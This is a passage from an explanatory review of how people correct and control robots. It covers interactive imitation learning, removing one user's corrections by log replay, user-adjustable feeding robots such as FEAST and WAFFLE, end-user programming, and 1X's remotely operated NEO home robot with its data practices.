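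That comparison changes both the timing of the corrections and the way the policy learns from them. Jiang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on the first type of policy, using the fewest demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

| How the policy learns | Without preview | With preview | Two runs with preview, three without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the person's movement (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
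| Learns to prefer it to the rejected plan (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The preview alone hardly helped. Plain imitation of a mixture of early and late corrections did almost as well as PHIL at its best, but PHIL did very badly with the same mixture. Each task's rate comes from only 25 runs, so the small gaps mean little, but the drop from 54 to 12 per cent is hard to dismiss. In a kitchen, the owner would probably supply such a mixture, because nobody catches every mistake early. The clearest benefit of early correction was that the policies made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements.

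*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets people correct a policy with no robot present. The user moves a handheld gripper with a phone attached. The phone sends camera images to a server, which runs the policy and returns the path a robot would take. The phone's screen shows that path as a row of virtual coins. The user follows the coins if the path looks right, and otherwise demonstrates a better one.

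On a block-sorting task, 50 corrections made this way brought a real robot to a score of 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.88 after 50 corrections made on the robot itself. With 20 test runs each, the scores are effectively tied, but each correction took an average of 55.7 seconds, versus 91.5 on the robot. The coins can't show how hard the gripper will press or whether an object will slip. A person's hand also doesn't drift as the robot's does, so the corrections only approximately cover the robot's mistakes.

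The retraining runs in the background. Each training batch is half original demonstrations and half new corrections. The server receives the updated policy after every 100 training steps, so users can see the effect of their corrections within minutes. Fang and colleagues do not describe anyone approving the new version.

### Learning when a fix is needed

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, leave the trained policy unchanged and add a small second one that adjusts its output. They call this *adaptive residual correction*:

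executed movement = policy's movement + gate × adjustment

In eight to ten runs per task, a person used a handheld controller to nudge a humanoid robot's arm whenever it was going wrong. The researchers trained the gate, which is either 0 or 1, on the five states just before each nudge, so that it would open where a person was about to step in. The nudges mostly moved the arm's seven joints in two or three combinations, so the researchers restricted the adjustments to these. The robot then tried adjustments by itself, and a reward for completing the task determined which ones it learned.

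On three precision tasks, such as stacking cups, successes rose from the original policy's 12 in 36 attempts to 27. A version that copied the person's nudges succeeded 11 times, but it could also move all seven joints freely, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

With this method, the person influences when the robot adjusts its movement and in which directions, but the reward determines the actual adjustment. That works for stacking cups, where success is easy to define. The owner of the mug with the glued handle would get the grip she wants only if the reward accounted for the glue. She could restore the original behaviour exactly by keeping the gate closed, but that would also switch off any corrections from other people's nudges.

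### Removing one person's corrections

After some weeks, one of three people sharing a robot might move out, withdraw consent or turn out to have taught it badly. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) ask whether the operator can then recover the robot that would exist if that person had never corrected it. Real people can't repeat weeks of corrections to show what that robot would be like, so the researchers used scripted users in two simulations, which they could rerun without one of the users.

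In one simulation, a robot carries an object through either a low or a high gap in a wall. User A prefers the low gap, while users B and C prefer the high one. Each user has four sessions of ten attempts, and after every session the system trains the policy for 200 steps. Half of the training data come from that session's corrections, a quarter from stored earlier corrections, and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

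The system also adds an entry to a log after each session. It contains:

- who corrected the robot, and when
- the corrections, along with what the robot would have done at each of those moments
- the random seed and the number of training steps
- a checkpoint, which is a copy of the policy from before the update.

To remove someone by *replay*, the operator restores the checkpoint from just before that person's first session, then repeats all later training except that person's, in the original order and with the same seeds.

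When users corrected the robot by taking over, replay came as close to the target as random variation in training allows. The more obvious method is to delete the person's data and retrain once on everything else mixed together. In the task with the gaps, the result of that method was about 1.3 times as far from the target as a change of random seed would put it.

Pathak and Krishna tested whether the method failed because users were correcting a robot that others had already taught. They had everyone correct a robot that never changed, so that no one's corrections could depend on anyone else's. The error in the task with the gaps stayed the same, so the method failed there mainly because mixing the data lost the order of the sessions. In the other task, with a simulated arm, the error fell by 26 per cent, so dependence between users accounted for part of it.

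Order matters in this set-up because each session's training continues from the previous one. Ai and colleagues restart from the same initial policy every round and train on all the data together, so their training doesn't depend on session order in this way. Simply deleting a person's data might work better with their method, but Pathak and Krishna did not test it.

### When a correction contains someone else's teaching

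Removal is harder when people only nudge the robot. The system then records a blend of two commands, as on the assistive arm, except that α is now the user's share:

recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's choice

Suppose A has taught the robot to head down towards the low gap at a speed of 10, and B wants it to go up at 10. With α = 0.3, the system records 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4 as B's correction. The robot's own action has 70 per cent of the weight, so the recorded correction still points towards A's gap. Had the robot been heading straight on, without A's teaching, the system would have recorded +3. Deleting A's data doesn't remove or correct the −4, because it is stored as B's.

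| Method | After takeovers | After nudges at α = 0.3 | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in order | Reaches the target | Keeps too much of the person's influence | A complete log, and repeating the later training |
| Retraining once on mixed data | Misses the target | Removes no more than doing nothing | One new round of training |
| Carrying on without the person | Most habits fade, but one may persist | The tested habit fades if the others notice every violation | More corrections from everyone else |

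Replay left too much of the removed person's influence when α was between 0.2 and 0.6. It removed as much as random variation allows at 0.1 and from 0.8 upwards, where the record is mostly the user's own choice. Pathak and Krishna also tried rebuilding the nudges from each user's true wishes, which no real operator would know. This left the robot with fewer of the removed person's habits but brought its actions hardly any closer to the target overall. The removed person had also affected which situations the other users encountered, and no log can contain the corrections those users would have made in different situations.

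Two other methods made the robot perform worse. One trained the policy to fit the person's corrections less well, which lowered the simulated arm's success rate from 76 to 54 per cent. The other gave each user a separate add-on network and then deleted one of these networks, which lowered the success rate to 2 per cent because the networks had learned to work together.

Replay takes little compute in these simulations. Removing A means repeating at most eight sessions, or 1,600 training steps, on a small network, whereas a single round of training for the large policy in *I3L* takes 40,000 steps. The log is also a privacy risk because it contains the data the person wants removed, so the operator has to delete the old log and the affected checkpoints after the replay.

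The users in these results were programs with fixed preferences, whereas real people change their minds and mix takeovers with nudges. One user's entire influence was only 1 to 1.75 times as large as the random variation between training runs. The differences between methods show up in averages over many simulations, but an operator with a single robot could not check whether a removal had worked.

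A robot's behaviour alone may not reveal whether its policy retains traces of removed data. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, found that editing a policy can repair its behaviour while leaving detectable evidence of the removed data. Editing can also reduce that evidence while moving the behaviour further from that of a policy retrained without the data.

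### Whose correction prevails

The simulated users disagreed about the gap, and no one had decided whose preference the robot should follow, but the training schedule still influenced the result. Mixing the data shifted the robot towards whichever user came first in each round, and reversing the order changed the favoured user from A to C. Training session by session therefore seems to favour people who correct the robot later.

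People who take over more often also supply more of the training data. In a study by Ai and colleagues, three operators separately taught a robot arm to hang up mugs. One drove the arm for 34.6 per cent of the first round, and the others for about 16 per cent each. If they had shared one robot, the first operator would have had roughly twice as much influence on its training as either of the others.

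Old corrections can keep affecting a robot even when everyone still using it disagrees with them. In another simulation by Pathak and Krishna, a user left and all the remaining users opposed that person's choice of gap. After eight more rounds of takeovers, about 15 per cent of the habit remained, because the training still used the departed user's stored corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced it to about 2 per cent.

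Sharing can also benefit people who want the same thing. Fang and colleagues had four people in different rooms improve one block-sorting policy, and all four wanted the blocks sorted the same way. With 48 corrections from one room, the robot scored 0.86 there and 0.87 in the other rooms. With 12 corrections from each room, its score fell to 0.81 in the first room but rose to 0.93 in the others.

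Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, warn that conflicting feedback from different people can confuse a learning robot. An alternative is to settle the conflict by an explicit rule outside the training. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, do this for a robot that gives older people physical tests. Each option starts with the same score, and arguments for and against it raise or lower that score:

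E = total strength of arguments for − total strength of arguments against

new score = s + (1 − s) × E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive, and s − s × E²/(1 + E²) otherwise

Here s is the starting score. Suppose a caregiver has a reason of strength 0.6 to repeat a test, but the patient feels unsafe, with strength 0.5. If repeating and stopping both start at 0.5, repeating ends up slightly higher, at about 0.505 to 0.495. If the robot then detects a risk of falling, with strength 0.7, repeating drops to about 0.37 and stopping rises to 0.63.

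Everyone can inspect this calculation, and a new argument changes the result without any retraining. Whoever sets the strengths still has a lot of power, since changing the strength of the risk of falling from 0.7 to 0.05 would reverse the decision. Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with choices between named options, such as repeating a test or not. The method would be harder to apply to a takeover, which records a movement but not the reason for it.

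### Accepting or refusing an update

People can refuse a bad update only if they can recognise one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can, with 280 participants who corrected a simulated agent collecting coloured balls on a grid. After each of five updates, most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. A control group got every update automatically, and only 65 per cent of those updates improved the agent's average score across different grids.

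Participants who watched both versions on the grid they had just corrected judged harmful updates correctly 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for those who watched them on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most. Yet the first group gave higher ratings for how well the demonstration showed the effect of their feedback. Similarly, an owner who watches the robot wash the same mug again may be satisfied and not notice that it now grips glasses too hard.

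The researchers could search for the most revealing grid because they had set the scoring rules themselves, which gave them the numerical score they needed for what the user wanted. In a shared home, each person would need their own score, and an update that raises one person's score could lower another's. Solomon and colleagues gave each participant a separate agent, so nobody had to accept an update that someone else had approved.

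It can also be difficult to find out who taught the robot an unwanted habit. When one of three users was clearly harmful, Pathak and Krishna identified that person from the log in 85 to 95 per cent of simulations. With six users whose preferences were random, replaying the log without each user in turn ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections did. A household could restore an old checkpoint without knowing who was responsible, but it would lose everything anyone had taught the robot since then.

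## Feeding robots that users adjust at home

Most people who corrected robots in these experiments could have done the task by hand, but people who cannot eat unaided would otherwise need someone to feed them. They would use a feeding robot several times a day. The robot picks up a piece of food, brings it to the user's mouth and waits for the user to take a bite. The user may want to choose the next piece, when the fork moves, how fast it moves and how close it comes.

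### Do users want the robot to decide more?

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked people with mobility impairments whether more autonomy is always better in a feeding robot. Ten participants each ate 15 bites in a laboratory from a choice of three foods, according to *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025). *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that users did not uniformly prefer more autonomy, and that their preferences depended on comfort, predictability and how well the robot's behaviour suited the situation. This is a reason not to build one fixed level of autonomy into a feeding robot, though 15 bites can't show what people would choose after a week of meals.

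The study also estimated the share of attempts in which a robot must pick up the food to be worth using. Later work relies on this threshold, but it is uncertain. The 2020 paper put it at 70 per cent, while Nanavati and colleagues recalculated it from the raw data with a geometric mean and got 80 per cent. A geometric mean can't be higher than the ordinary average of the same numbers, so they may have averaged the failure rates that users would tolerate instead.

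### Ten meals at home

Nanavati and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, wanted a robot that could feed people whole meals outside the laboratory. They designed it with a man who had quadriplegia and worked on the project as a *community researcher*. Together they listed what can go wrong at a meal: the user coughs or gets drawn into a conversation, the robot misses the food, or the voice control misrecognizes a command. The community researcher observed that users could solve many of these problems themselves if they had enough control. He died before the planned trial in his home, and a friend with a similar injury took over his role.

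Users operate the robot through a web page on their own phone or computer. When they tap a piece of food in the camera image, the robot skewers it and pulls back to a resting position. Another tap moves the fork to their mouth. They can pause any movement and then retry it, go back, or drive the arm directly with on-screen buttons.

Five people with motor impairments and the new community researcher each ate one meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria. Across the six meals, they solved 47 of 71 problems without help. One man solved 22 of those 47, most of them caused by browser pop-ups that kept covering the page, while another participant solved only 2 of 12. Each person's median time per bite was between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The slowest user gave commands by voice, so he couldn't send the fork away while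 he was chewing.

Most users rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence. The worst usability grade, an F, came from a man who could already feed himself some foods with a custom-made fork holder.

The researchers left direct driving and most settings out of these meals. The community researcher then used the full system at home for five days and fed himself all ten meals. He spent some days in bed and others in his wheelchair, so the positions of the robot, the plate and his head varied between meals. He started each meal by checking the saved arm positions and changing those that no longer fitted.

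| What went wrong | What he did |
|---|---|
| His computer was in the arm's way | Moved the resting position and tested the movement until the arm kept well clear |
| The robot didn't recognise his face reliably | Adjusted the position from which the camera looks at him |
| The software mistook reflections on his forehead for a face | Had a caregiver put a cap on his head |
| Face recognition still failed in some light | Drove the fork to his mouth himself |
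| The robot found no acceptable path to the food | Drove the arm to a better starting point and let it continue from there |
| The fork came down off-centre | Paused the arm above the food and drove the last part |

At first, one user had to steer the fork to his mouth through many separate movements. He changed the robot's resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, and after that he needed only one button. This asynchronous change, made before the movement, greatly simplified the synchronous steering. Nanavati and colleagues hadn't anticipated this use of the setting.

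He often needed manual control. The robot picked up at least 80 per cent of bites by itself in five of the ten meals, and delivered at least 80 per cent by itself in six. He still found it "weirdly empowering" to eat slowly without getting frustrated at how someone else was feeding him. He didn't want to control everything, though, and when the researchers discussed letting him edit the robot's model of surrounding obstacles, he asked them to automate it. He also wanted the fork to approach from below his eyes, but no setting allowed this.

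Nanavati and colleagues conclude that adjustable settings let users adapt a robot to their surroundings, and that a choice of autonomy levels lets them get past its failures. They add that the benefits depend on the situation. One user could eat while watching television but not while working, because he writes by dictation and had to watch the robot. One caregiver said that on rushed days there would be no time to set up the robot.

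These conclusions rest on one man who had helped develop the system. Researchers set up the robot and monitored its software at every meal. The man had eaten the earlier cafeteria meal without most of the settings, but the study didn't test how he would manage at home without them. The recoveries are still direct evidence of human agency, because his actions changed where the fork went, including when the robot had no workable plan.

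### Changing the robot by asking

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) lets users describe the change they want in their own words, whereas a settings menu offers only the options its designers thought of. The robot can also hold a drink to the user's mouth and bring a cloth for wiping it.

Jenamani and colleagues began by showing videos of a feeding robot to 21 people who need help with eating and asking what they would want from it. Their requests fell into 46 types and often conflicted. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached their head, while another had a breathing tube and had to eat slowly. One wanted it to choose the bites during conversation, while another said that pressing a switch and then waiting would feel like losing control. Some expected their needs to change as their illness progressed. The researchers concluded that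 the robot had to be adaptable, understandable and safe even after users had changed it.

Each of FEAST's skills, such as picking up a bite, is a *behaviour tree*, a branching plan made of small steps. The steps have settings with readable names and fixed ranges. Speed can be low, medium or high, for example, and the wait before the robot continues by itself can last from 5 to 100 seconds. A spoken or typed request goes through four stages:

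1. A language model, GPT-4o, translates the request into a list of changes to settings or steps.
2. The software checks that the settings and steps on the list exist. If they don't, it returns the errors to the model, which gets up to three more tries.
3. A safety check rejects any value outside its range. The only steps that users can add are a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat from positions that the researchers have tested.
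4. The software makes the permitted changes, and the language model writes a short summary of what changed and what didn't, which appears on the user's screen.

Users can also type questions about how the robot currently behaves. An occupational therapist who tried FEAST asked it to bring the cloth to 3 centimetres from the face, and the system rejected the request because it was outside the safety limits. When the therapist asked how close the cloth could come, the system gave 15 centimetres, though it had accepted 7 in the home study. Either the limits had changed or the answer was wrong. Users can't change the limits, but researchers can. For one home user, they reduced the minimum distance from 7 centimetres to 6.

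### One request, five attempts

Two people tested FEAST at home, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury. By default, users nodded to signal that they had finished drinking. When the user with multiple sclerosis leaned forward, the software wrongly detected a nod, and the robot moved the straw away too soon. She asked to end sips with a button instead.

| What she asked for | Bites end by | Sips end by | Wipes end by |
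|---|---|---|---|
| (Default settings) | Force sensor | Nod | Nod |
| A button when taking a sip | Button | Button | Button |
| Sensing for bites | Sensor | Sensor | Sensor |
| A button only when taking a sip | Button | Button | Button |
| Sensing for bites, but not for sips or wiping | Sensor | Automatic | Automatic |
| Sensors for the utensil, a button for sips, a button for wiping | Sensor | Button | Button |

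Between the first two requests, she asked the system what currently ended a transfer and what the alternatives were. She used terms from its answers in the request that finally worked.

All of these changes passed the safety check, since a button is as safe for bites as it is for sips. The check blocks dangerous values but can't detect misunderstandings, so users have to find them by reading the summary. One request from the other user reached the system as "Top show continue confirmation pages", apparently because "Stop" was misheard. The system turned the confirmations on, the summary showed this, and he rephrased the request. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that this safeguard can fail, because a language model also writes the explanations and can get them wrong.

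FEAST lacks settings for some user preferences. The user with multiple sclerosis wanted a lot of sauce on her potatoes and less on her chicken, but FEAST has one dipping depth for all foods, so she would have had to change the depth between bites.

### How FEAST compares with other systems

By Jenamani and colleagues' count, FEAST could handle 36 of the 46 types of request, the Washington robot 17, and an earlier system, FLAIR, could handle 15. Nobody tried the three side by side, and the list of requests came from the interviews that had guided FEAST's design. The count also gives every type of request the same weight. FEAST needs an experimenter to change the arm's fixed positions, the settings that the Washington user relied on most.

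The occupational therapist made up ten scenarios and preferred the adjusted robot to the default one in all of them. This is weak evidence, because each scenario contained a reason to change the default.

The home study of FEAST is more informative. Its two users each ate one meal alone, one in front of the television and one with a researcher for company. On average, the robot succeeded in 89 per cent of its attempts to pick up food and 93 per cent of its attempts to deliver it. Both users felt more in control and more independent than with their caregivers. However, researchers intervened 18 times over the six meals, often because of a network fault, and answered 20 questions. Both users had helped to develop FEAST, so newcomers would probably need more help.

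Their settings differed most at the meals with company. The man with the spinal cord injury didn't want the robot to react whenever he opened his mouth to speak, so he recorded a few examples of holding his mouth open for five seconds and a few of other movements. The language model used these examples to write a program that detected the new gesture. The user with multiple sclerosis kept the ordinary gesture, which in her case registered only when she opened her mouth very wide. Her companion sat across from the robot, so she had the arm retreat after every bite.

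She also set the wait before the next bite to 100 seconds, the longest allowed, and then ended up watching the countdown during the conversation. Users who can adjust a robot can also choose poor settings. She said she would choose a longer wait next time, which would require a higher limit.

### Feeling in control without giving commands

Countdowns and confirmation pages require the user's attention. Gupta and colleagues propose *implicit control*, in which the robot acts by itself but adjusts to things the user does anyway, such as chewing, talking or frowning. They argue that people can feel in control of such a robot without giving it explicit commands. They base this on a new analysis of comments from tests of two feeding robots.

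*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that times bites for a feeding robot. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that picks up vibrations from the throat. From one second of this data, a neural network predicts how long it will be until the next bite. The fork moves forward if the prediction is at or below a threshold, normally 6 seconds, and otherwise stops. For example, the fork advances if the prediction is 4 seconds, but stops in mid-air if the user then starts to talk and the prediction rises to 8. Raising the threshold makes the robot more assertive.

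The predictions are rough, off by 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 for always guessing the mean. Some participants had earlier moved the fork themselves by holding down a button. WAFFLE's decisions to move or stop matched theirs 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a robot that never moved. Padmanabha and colleagues point out that many timings can be acceptable, so ratings from people who eat with the robot matter more.

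Fifteen people without motor impairments compared WAFFLE with two other methods while strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement. With each method, they ate three bites alone and three during a conversation.

| What brings the fork | Timing appropriate when alone | Timing appropriate in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A timer, every 45 seconds | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| The user turns to the camera and opens their mouth | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
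| WAFFLE | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Participants felt more in control with WAFFLE than with the timer, and about as much as when they opened their mouths to signal for the fork. Thirteen of the 15 ranked WAFFLE first overall. Two people with motor impairments also used it at home, for six bites alone and six in company. Both gave it 7 out of 7 for control when eating alone, but they tried no other method. They had used FEAST in an earlier study, and their conditions and input devices match those of its two home users, so the two studies probably don't provide independent evidence from disabled users.

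These results support the claim that people can feel in control without a deliberate signal for each bite, but participants could still command the robot. In a practice session, they learned that speaking, chewing and large head movements stop the fork and that keeping still lets it continue, so they could shake their heads to stop it on purpose. For some, natural behaviour became a set of rather awkward commands. One participant described having to come up with something to delay the robot, and some felt they had to stay unnaturally still to get a bite.

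CRAFTT, from a team at Imperial College London, is a better test because its users didn't know how it worked. Its software infers how comfortable a person is from camera tracking of their facial expressions, head movements and gaze. It then adjusts how fast the fork approaches and how far from the mouth it stops. Twenty-six people without motor impairments compared it with a version that didn't adapt, without being told which was which. Several noticed that the robot was reacting to them. Some liked it because it had become faster, others because it had become slower.

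Gupta and colleagues classed 13 of 15 relevant comments as describing control through the robot's responsiveness. But participants had been asked which robot they would continue with and why, not whether they felt in control. One researcher sorted the comments, starting from themes the team expected to find. One participant "really felt I could stop it with my reactions", although the paper describes CRAFTT as adjusting speed and distance and mentions no reaction that stops the arm. That person may have had a strong sense of agency without being able to stop the arm. An experiment could test this by giving people a robot that replays adjustments it made in response to somebody else. If they felt just as much in control, the feeling wouldn't depend on their own influence.

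### When the robot misreads a cue

WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect that a person was still chewing, so the person had to watch the fork, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary. One participant complained of being smothered with food when hoping to talk. Gupta and colleagues found that such errors left people feeling less in control because they could no longer predict what the robot would do. A few participants preferred to call the fork by opening their mouths because that signal was explicit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people who otherwise depend on a caregiver may tolerate more errors, but they have comments from only two such people.

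The robot also stopped by mistake when participants opened their mouths for the arriving fork, because the software took this movement as a reason to stop. For the home tests, Padmanabha and colleagues made the robot complete its approach once the fork was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This prevents the false stops, but turning away or starting to speak no longer halts the fork over the last few centimetres, where an unwanted movement matters most. The FEAST robot used in those tests has a physical emergency stop, and Gupta and colleagues say that designers can combine implicit control with an explicit override.

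Users can make WAFFLE more cautious with the assertiveness setting, but they can't use it to indicate which movement the software misread. The FEAST user whose nod was misread could address the problem more directly by replacing the nod with a button.

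## Household robots programmed by owners or driven by remote operators

When the feeding-robot user with multiple sclerosis made a button end her sips, she changed the robot's program, and from then on it followed her rule without being asked. Yang and colleagues compared this kind of control with three others. They asked 21 people to imagine owning four versions of the same household robot:

- The *fully autonomous* robot carries out commands using a program its manufacturer wrote, and does some chores unasked.
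- The *user-programmed* robot learns chores from its owner's demonstrations and then does them by itself.
- The *third-party* robot does the chores its owner schedules, with a professional driving it remotely.
- The *user-driven* robot moves only as its owner drives it, from any distance.

Participants rated how much agency they would feel with each robot, and Yang and colleagues fitted a model to the ratings. The model predicts a rating of 3.365 for the user-driven robot. The prediction is 0.865 lower if the robot acts autonomously and 1.996 lower if a third party programs or drives it. If both are true, both reductions apply, but 0.980 is added back.

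| Robot | Acts autonomously | Third party involved | Sum of effects | Predicted rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-driven | No | No | 0 | 3.4 |
| User-programmed | Yes | No | −0.865 | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Yes, the manufacturer | −0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 = −1.881 | 1.5 |
| Third-party | No | Yes, the operator | −1.996 | 1.4 |

The 0.980 is an *interaction*, a term that applies only when both conditions hold. It slightly more than cancels the deduction for autonomy. When somebody else is in charge, the rating therefore differs by only 0.115 points between a robot that person programmed in advance and one they are driving live. The user-programmed robot scores a full point higher than the fully autonomous one, even though both work by themselves, because it avoids the third-party deduction.

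Yang and colleagues conclude that third-party involvement reduces the sense of agency much more than autonomy does. This is clearest for robots that somebody drives, where replacing the owner with a professional lowers it by 2 points. For autonomous robots, replacing the owner's program with the manufacturer's lowers it by about 1 point, not much more than the 0.9-point drop when an owner programs the robot instead of driving it.

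They also describe user programming as highly preserving the sense of agency, which overstates a rating of 2.5 on a scale where 3 is neutral. The description of the user-programmed robot also included an option for owners to take over with a controller if they were unsatisfied. The descriptions of the fully autonomous and third-party robots did not, so some of the difference may be due to the takeover option rather than the programming.

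### How risk and trust changed the choice

Participants then ranked the four robots for eight tasks. Yang and colleagues left two tasks out of the analysis because participants found them confusing or made different assumptions about them. Participants considered watering plants and fetching the mail the least risky of the other six, and for these they favoured the two robots that act by themselves. More than a third mentioned worries about security or trust, such as a stranger seeing their address on a parcel. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the user-driven robot first and the fully autonomous one last. This fits the researchers' prediction that people want more control when more can go wrong.

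The prediction worked less well for feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother while the user is out of town. The user-driven robot was again the most common first choice, but only 43 per cent ranked the user-programmed robot above the one driven by a third party. Some thought the mother would feel less lonely if a human was controlling the robot, and one compared the operator to a pet sitter. About a fifth of participants said they distrusted third parties, and all of them preferred the robot they had programmed.

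Trust in the third party also raised agency ratings, by 1.25 points in the model. This brings the third-party robot to 2.6, about level with the user-programmed one. Trusting an operator doesn't give the owner any more ways to direct or stop the robot, so the sense of agency can rise while human agency stays the same.

These results come from a small convenience sample at an American university. Eighteen of the 21 participants were women, all were between 18 and 34, and none used any of the four robots. Experience using them could change the rankings considerably. The people who tried the prosthetic hand felt most in control in manual mode, but gave that mode the fewest votes for daily use. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants already doubted that they could drive a robot well.

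### How owners program a robot

In *end-user programming*, the person who uses a robot specifies its behaviour without expert programming. A demonstration is often the easiest way to specify a movement. The owner of a mug with a glued handle could guide the robot's arm through a wash with the gripper around the mug's body, and the robot would train its policy to imitate the recording. A single demonstration doesn't show whether this grip is for one mug, all mugs or anything with a handle, so she would also have to demonstrate the ordinary grip on another mug.

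With rules, the owner can state such conditions explicitly. In *trigger-action programming*, each rule consists of an event and what the robot should do when it occurs. Suppose an owner who is going away writes this rule:

*When the moisture sensor in the fern's pot reads below 30 per cent, pour in 200 millilitres of water.*

The robot checks the sensor every ten minutes, but water takes an hour to soak down to it. The five checks after the first watering still find dry soil, so the robot waters the fern six times, using 1.2 litres, before the reading rises. The robot has followed the rule perfectly, so the owner fixes the rule by adding a condition: *and the last watering was at least 12 hours ago*. She can see exactly what the new line changes, which she couldn't if she had retrained a neural network.

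Some systems help users find mistakes before the robot acts. PRogramAR uses augmented reality to simulate the robot's intended behaviour in the real room, and immediately checks whether the robot can execute each rule. Seventeen people aged 18 to 83 used it to program a robot for three collaborative tasks. Such a preview could reveal that the arm can't reach the watering can. It probably wouldn't reveal the problem with the fern, because each pour looks right and the mistake concerns how quickly the soil absorbs water.

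An owner could also say, "Water the fern when it's dry, but never twice in one day", and have a language model write the rule. This saves her from learning a notation, but the model may misinterpret the request, as it did several times when the FEAST user wanted a button only for her sips. It therefore still helps if owners can read the stored rule, even if they never write one themselves.

### When the robot is also company

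Programming a robot could make it less appealing as company, because someone who has specified each of its reactions may find it hard to treat them as the robot's own responses. *Balancing User Control and Perceived Robot Social Agency* (Zhang, Queiroz and Sebo, 2025) tested this with 57 people. The study focused on *perceived social agency*, the impression that a robot is an autonomous and intelligent social being. One group customised the robot's behaviour in detail with program blocks, another made broader choices on a form, and a third couldn't program it.

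Both kinds of programming brought the robot's behaviour closer to what people wanted. The form preserved the robot's perceived social agency better than the blocks did, and the interaction was more engaging, so Zhang and colleagues recommend moderate customisation. But the interfaces differed in format as well as detail, so the blocks may have done worse because they looked like code rather than because they gave people more control. Losing perceived social agency would matter for a robot that plays board games with people, but hardly for one that washes dishes.

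### NEO and its remote Experts

NEO, a humanoid robot from the American company 1X, combines several of the survey's options. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Owners give it a list of chores and a time to do them. For a chore it doesn't know, they can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*, the company's launch announcement). Owners can also drive the robot themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*.

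1X describes autonomous work as the default for its NEO robot, whereas Fortune (2025) reported that a remote operator would carry out the scheduled chores. Fortune's description may be closer to the truth at first. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's founder and chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that remote operators would initially do most of the work. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (November 2026), from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, recounts an early press trial in which a person in a headset drove NEO the whole time. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

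Customers were still waiting for their NEO robots in November 2026. 1X said it had sold its first year's production of more than 10,000 robots in five days, but these were pre-orders with a refundable $200 deposit. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) give each buyer a place on a waiting list but no promised delivery date. On 30 April, 1X (2026) announced that its Californian factory had started full-scale production and that the first robots would go to its laboratory and to internal home testing. On 10 November, SMARTmania reported that employees had priority for the early robots and that some American customers should get theirs before the end of the year. Information about NEO's controls therefore still comes from 1X's promises and press reports, not from owners' experience.

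An Expert can connect only after the owner schedules a session and then lets the Expert in by voice or phone. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while the Expert is connected, so people in the room can see that somebody is controlling the robot, but an owner who is away from home can't. The third-party robot in the survey had much weaker protections, since its operator could log in whenever it was switched on, so its low agency rating may not apply to NEO.

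Owners can end a remote operator's session at any time, according to AiNews' *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches*, an article written with help from ChatGPT. How well this works will depend on what the robot does once the session ends. For example, if the owner disconnects the operator while NEO is holding a glass above a stone floor, the robot's own software has to put the glass down safely.

The Expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at roughly the eye height of an adult. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but SMARTmania points out that everything else stays visible, including letters on the table. Owners can also mark forbidden areas, such as bedrooms and bathrooms. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the robot is not allowed to enter these areas under remote control, while SMARTmania reports that it doesn't enter them at all. If SMARTmania is right, NEO can't clean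 a bathroom that its owner has closed to remote operators.

### What becomes of the recordings

1X uses the Expert sessions to improve the model that runs NEO, so an Expert who folds one family's laundry may change how the robot folds laundry for other families. The family can choose whether to contribute, but 1X decides what the model learns from the recording and when the new version is ready.

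TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X as saying that owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that the company doesn't sell their data or use it to profile them. Børnich had sounded less flexible in interviews. The Jerusalem Post reported that early buyers would have to agree to let operators look into their homes so that the company could collect training data. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, he also presents privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data its owner shares. Owners may therefore feel pressure to share data even if they can opt out.

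Opting out also can't easily undo past training. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" a model trained on someone's sensitive data. Even in Pathak and Krishna's small simulations, removing one person's corrections required a complete log and a repeat of the later training. McGee also warned that recordings an owner believes to be private could be subject to a search warrant or obtained by an intruder.

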